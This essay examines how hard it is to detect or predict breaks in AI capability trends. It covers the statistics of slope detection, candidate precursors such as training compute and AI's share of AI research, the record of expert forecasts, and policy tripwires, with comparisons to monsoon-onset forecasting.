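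Ge and colleagues' proof uses a simplified model in which total ability is a product of S-curves. This model cannot produce the shorter doubling time seen since 2024. The percentage growth of each S-curve can only fall over time, so the percentage growth of their product can only fall too. The fitted version can produce the shorter doubling time because reasoning starts to add to the total partway through.

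Despite these failures, Ge and colleagues' broader point still holds: if progress depends on a series of separate advances, a smooth past trend does not guarantee the next advance. They say they aim to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, and they consider continued exponential growth plausible. Moving the inflection point later would also make their model fit the new data, so only forecasts with fixed parameters can test it.

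### Detecting a break takes about a year

Detecting a break after it has happened is different from predicting one, and even detection is slow. Suppose the doubling time falls from seven months to four, so that the horizon grows by 1/4 of a doubling a month instead of 1/7, a difference of 0.107 doublings a month. Suppose also that a new record-setting model arrives every two months and that individual models scatter around the trend by half a doubling.

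The analyst fits a line to the new models and compares its slope with the old one. The standard error of the new slope is

0.5 / √(sum of squared distances from the average date)

With six models, the sum is 70 and the standard error is 0.060, so the expected difference is only 1.8 standard errors. With seven models, which span a year at two-month intervals, the sum is 112, the standard error is 0.047, and the expected difference is 2.3 standard errors. The analyst still has only about a 60% chance of a significant result at the 5% level. An eighth model raises that chance to about 80%.

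The example assumes the old slope is known, which makes detection look easier than it is. An analyst who tries many possible break dates also needs stronger evidence, for the same reason as one who screens many predictors. Knowing the old line and the break date exactly would shorten the wait to about four models, or eight months, but nobody knows the date in advance. During the year it takes to detect the break, the horizon grows eightfold instead of a little over threefold, so a precursor would be valuable even if it brought detection forward by only six months.

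### Candidate precursors

Two recent overviews list quantities that might give earlier warning. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covers trends in the inputs to AI and in forecasters' expectations. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, recommends indicators for governments to track. Language models wrote most of the RAND report's first drafts, and the researchers checked and revised them.

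| Candidate | Latest reading | Proposed by | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | About 5 times more each year | Bengio and colleagues; Sarma and colleagues | Steady growth gives no date for a break |
| Research on reasoning methods | No agreed measure | Epoch AI, as an explanation of 2024 | Analysts identified it afterwards |
| AI's share of AI research | 26% at Anthropic in August 2026 | Sarma and colleagues | One company, rated by its own models |
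| Coding uplift | AI wrote over 80% of Anthropic's new code in May 2026 | Sarma and colleagues | Share of code does not measure speed |
| Expert forecasts | 8% to 20% chance of a threefold speed-up | Bengio and colleagues | No record of forecasting breaks |

Compute, the processing power used to train a model, is the best measured of these. Sarma and colleagues rate it highly robust, but their ratings cover how consistent and independent a signal is, not how well it predicts. Epoch AI estimated in May 2024 that training compute for the largest models was growing four to five times a year, and in 2026 Bengio and colleagues put the figure at about five. Because compute grew at nearly the same rate before and after the break, its growth cannot have signalled when the break would come. Compute may still matter as a condition for a break, and a sharp fall in its growth would be a sensible reason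 to expect slower progress.

AI's share of AI research is the precursor with the clearest mechanism, because progress could feed on itself if AI systems speed up the research that improves them. Sarma and colleagues call this share the leading indicator most relevant to rapid capability gains. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. That is a large change in six months, but Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and other companies may define "leads" differently. The series is also far too short to compare with any past break.

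Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that AI wrote 80% of the code merged into the company's products and systems. But a company can write far more code without making discoveries faster, for instance if experiments or a shortage of chips hold it back. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which experienced programmers believed that AI was speeding them up while it slowed them down by 19% on complex tasks. The study used older systems, so the 19% is probably out of date, but the gap between belief and measurement is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much faster AI makes them.

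### What was visible before the 2024 break

Some of these candidates existed before April 2024, and someone looking for the ingredients of reasoning models could have found them. Compute was growing fast, and researchers had known since 2022 that language models solve more problems when prompted to work step by step. Bengio and colleagues note that such prompting produced a sharp jump in models' ability to add large numbers.

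None of the analyses of the break cites an earlier forecast that named reasoning training and predicted a faster trend. Epoch AI and Ge and colleagues give reasoning a central role only in hindsight, and if another line of research had led to the break, it would have looked like the obvious precursor instead. Researchers in 2023 were also working on larger models, better data and new network designs, and anyone could have told an equally plausible story about each.

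Expert opinion moved before the break. Sarma and colleagues report that in a large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved from 2060 in 2022 to 2047 in 2023. The shift was in the right direction, but the question concerned a distant milestone, and the researchers had just seen the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The shift may have been a reaction to past progress rather than a sign of faster progress to come.

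AI's share of AI research fails this test because Anthropic's series starts in 2026. With only one break to explain, an indicator can also easily look like a precursor by luck. Suppose five useless indicators each had an independent 30% chance of rising in the year before the break. The chance that at least one rose is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. Investment and compute were rising every year anyway, so they were close to certain to rise before the break.

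### The experts' record

Forecasts of AI have a poor record over long periods. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2015 analysis of 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, which found that experts' predictions resembled both those of non-experts and past predictions that had failed. No one can yet score the forecasts that are still open, because human-level AI has not arrived.

Forecasts of specific tests are easier to score, and recent ones have been too cautious. Bengio and colleagues report that experts gave a 50% chance that AI would solve 55% of undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, by 2027, and 75% by 2030. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the benchmark's hardest tier in September 2026. The forecast and the score cover different problems, and Epoch AI had corrected many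 of them in the meantime, but these differences are unlikely to account for such a large error on harder problems.

Experts can underestimate progress without missing a break, by expecting a constant pace that is too low. Testing whether they can foresee breaks would require them to forecast the slope of a trend, with a set date for checking the forecast.

A pilot study that Bengio and colleagues describe comes closer. AI forecasting experts gave a median probability of 20% that AI would make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Superforecasters (people with a strong record across many subjects) gave 8%. Estimates, presumably the superforecasters', rose to 18% on the condition that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. So they treat research automation as a weak precursor.

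Making six years' progress in two years would be a threefold speed-up, which is larger than the best estimate for 2024. A single outcome would also be weak evidence of who was right. If the speed-up does not happen, a forecast of 20% gets a Brier score of 0.04 and a forecast of 8% gets 0.006, and both look excellent. Many questions about smaller changes would be more informative than one about a dramatic change.

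### Applying the tests from the monsoon

The monsoon record suggests six questions to ask of any precursor.

| Test | Monsoon onset over Kerala | Break in the AI trend |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed target | Present type of official rule since 2006 | Varies with the index, starting year and curve |
| Past cases | 21 onsets under that rule | One |
| Candidates screened | Unknown number | Unknown number |
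| Mechanism | Partly understood | Plausible for research automation |
| Stability | Predictors have changed | Training methods and tests keep changing |
| Forecasts issued in advance | 22, with 20 inside the window | No established record |

The target is the easiest of these to fix. A forecaster could state today that the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index will rise by more than 23 points in the year after GPT-6 Astra, a rate 50% faster than the trend since 2024. The existing trend gives about 182 points in September 2027, and the faster one gives 190. Recent scores have 90% intervals of about three points either way, so the eight-point difference should be visible. The forecaster would also need to say what happens to the forecast if Epoch AI recalculates the index or adds new tests.

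The shortage of cases is harder to fix. If breaks happen at random at a constant rate, one break in four years is compatible, at the 95% level, with rates from one every nine months to one every 160 years. Counting METR's series as a second break would narrow this range only by counting the same event twice. Ten more indices would not help much either, because they would not be independent cases, just as many districts under one monsoon are not.

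Other technologies might provide a base rate. Bengio and colleagues present scenarios for 2030, developed with the OECD, that include two historical comparisons. Passenger aircraft got faster from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. Antibiotic discovery was rapid from the 1940s to the 1960s and then slowed. Both show that rapid progress can end, but the researchers chose them to illustrate scenarios in which it does. A base rate would require a list of technologies chosen without looking at their later trends, a single definition of a break, and a count of the technologies that never had one.

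Stability is a greater problem for AI than for the monsoon. Companies train towards popular benchmarks, so a rise in scores can reflect preparation for the test. The forecast that the India Meteorological Department publishes in May doesn't change when the rain arrives, but forecasts of technology can affect the outcome. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, an observation about computer chips that the industry adopted as a target. A forecast of fast AI progress may attract money and talent that make it come true, or prompt regulation that makes it fail.

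A good causal mechanism can partly make up for having few past cases, and research automation has the best one here, though the size of its effect is uncertain. Bengio and colleagues note that AI agents beat human experts on two-hour research engineering tasks but did worse on eight-hour ones, and that real research involves unclear goals and long waits for results. These results probably understate what current systems can do. Unclear goals and long waits could still limit progress, though, and a precursor that rises from 26% to 50% would give little warning if progress sped up only near 100%.

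### Tripwires and reassessment

Some policy proposals would use such indicators as tripwires, thresholds that automatically trigger a response. Sarma and colleagues advise against this, pointing out that AI systems have already passed professional exams and saturated difficult tests without dramatic changes in policy. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute their meaning when a system crosses them, and the right response depends on circumstances.

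Their own summary nevertheless calls for "clear reassessment triggers", such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own or automating more than half of AI research. The two recommendations are compatible if crossing a threshold commits a government only to reviewing its plans. That seems a sensible use for precursors with no track record, since a false alarm then leads only to a review instead of an unnecessary restriction.

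The argument that past milestones did not change policy is less convincing. No one had committed to a response beforehand, so the lack of change is no evidence that such a commitment would fail. The better argument against automatic responses is that no one has measured how often the indicators give false alarms. A government that acts on an indicator with one past case cannot know whether one in ten of its alarms will be false or nine in ten.

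Even a trigger for review needs a precise definition. Anthropic's 26% can't be compared directly with the 50% threshold, because "leading" a piece of work is different from automating it and the threshold covers AI research as a whole. Without a named measure and someone outside the companies to check it, people would argue about whether the trigger had been met.

### A possible second break

The first outside check of this kind appeared on 5 November 2026, when, according to Globaia, METR published an assessment of Anthropic and estimated that progress there had about doubled. If the estimate is correct and the increase lasts, this could become the second case, and AI's share of AI research would have risen before it.

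It is too early to count it as one. According to Globaia's summary, METR says the public has to rely on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal. The assessment covers only one company. Its benchmark trend uses Anthropic's version of the capabilities index and includes unreleased models that outsiders cannot test. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached conclusions.

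The precursor and the outcome may also overlap. An estimate that research has sped up because AI does more of it is partly based on the share of research that AI does. A public index that rose clearly faster than 15.5 points a year, across several companies, would be a more independent test. If record-setting models keep appearing at the same rate, that test would probably take until late 2027.
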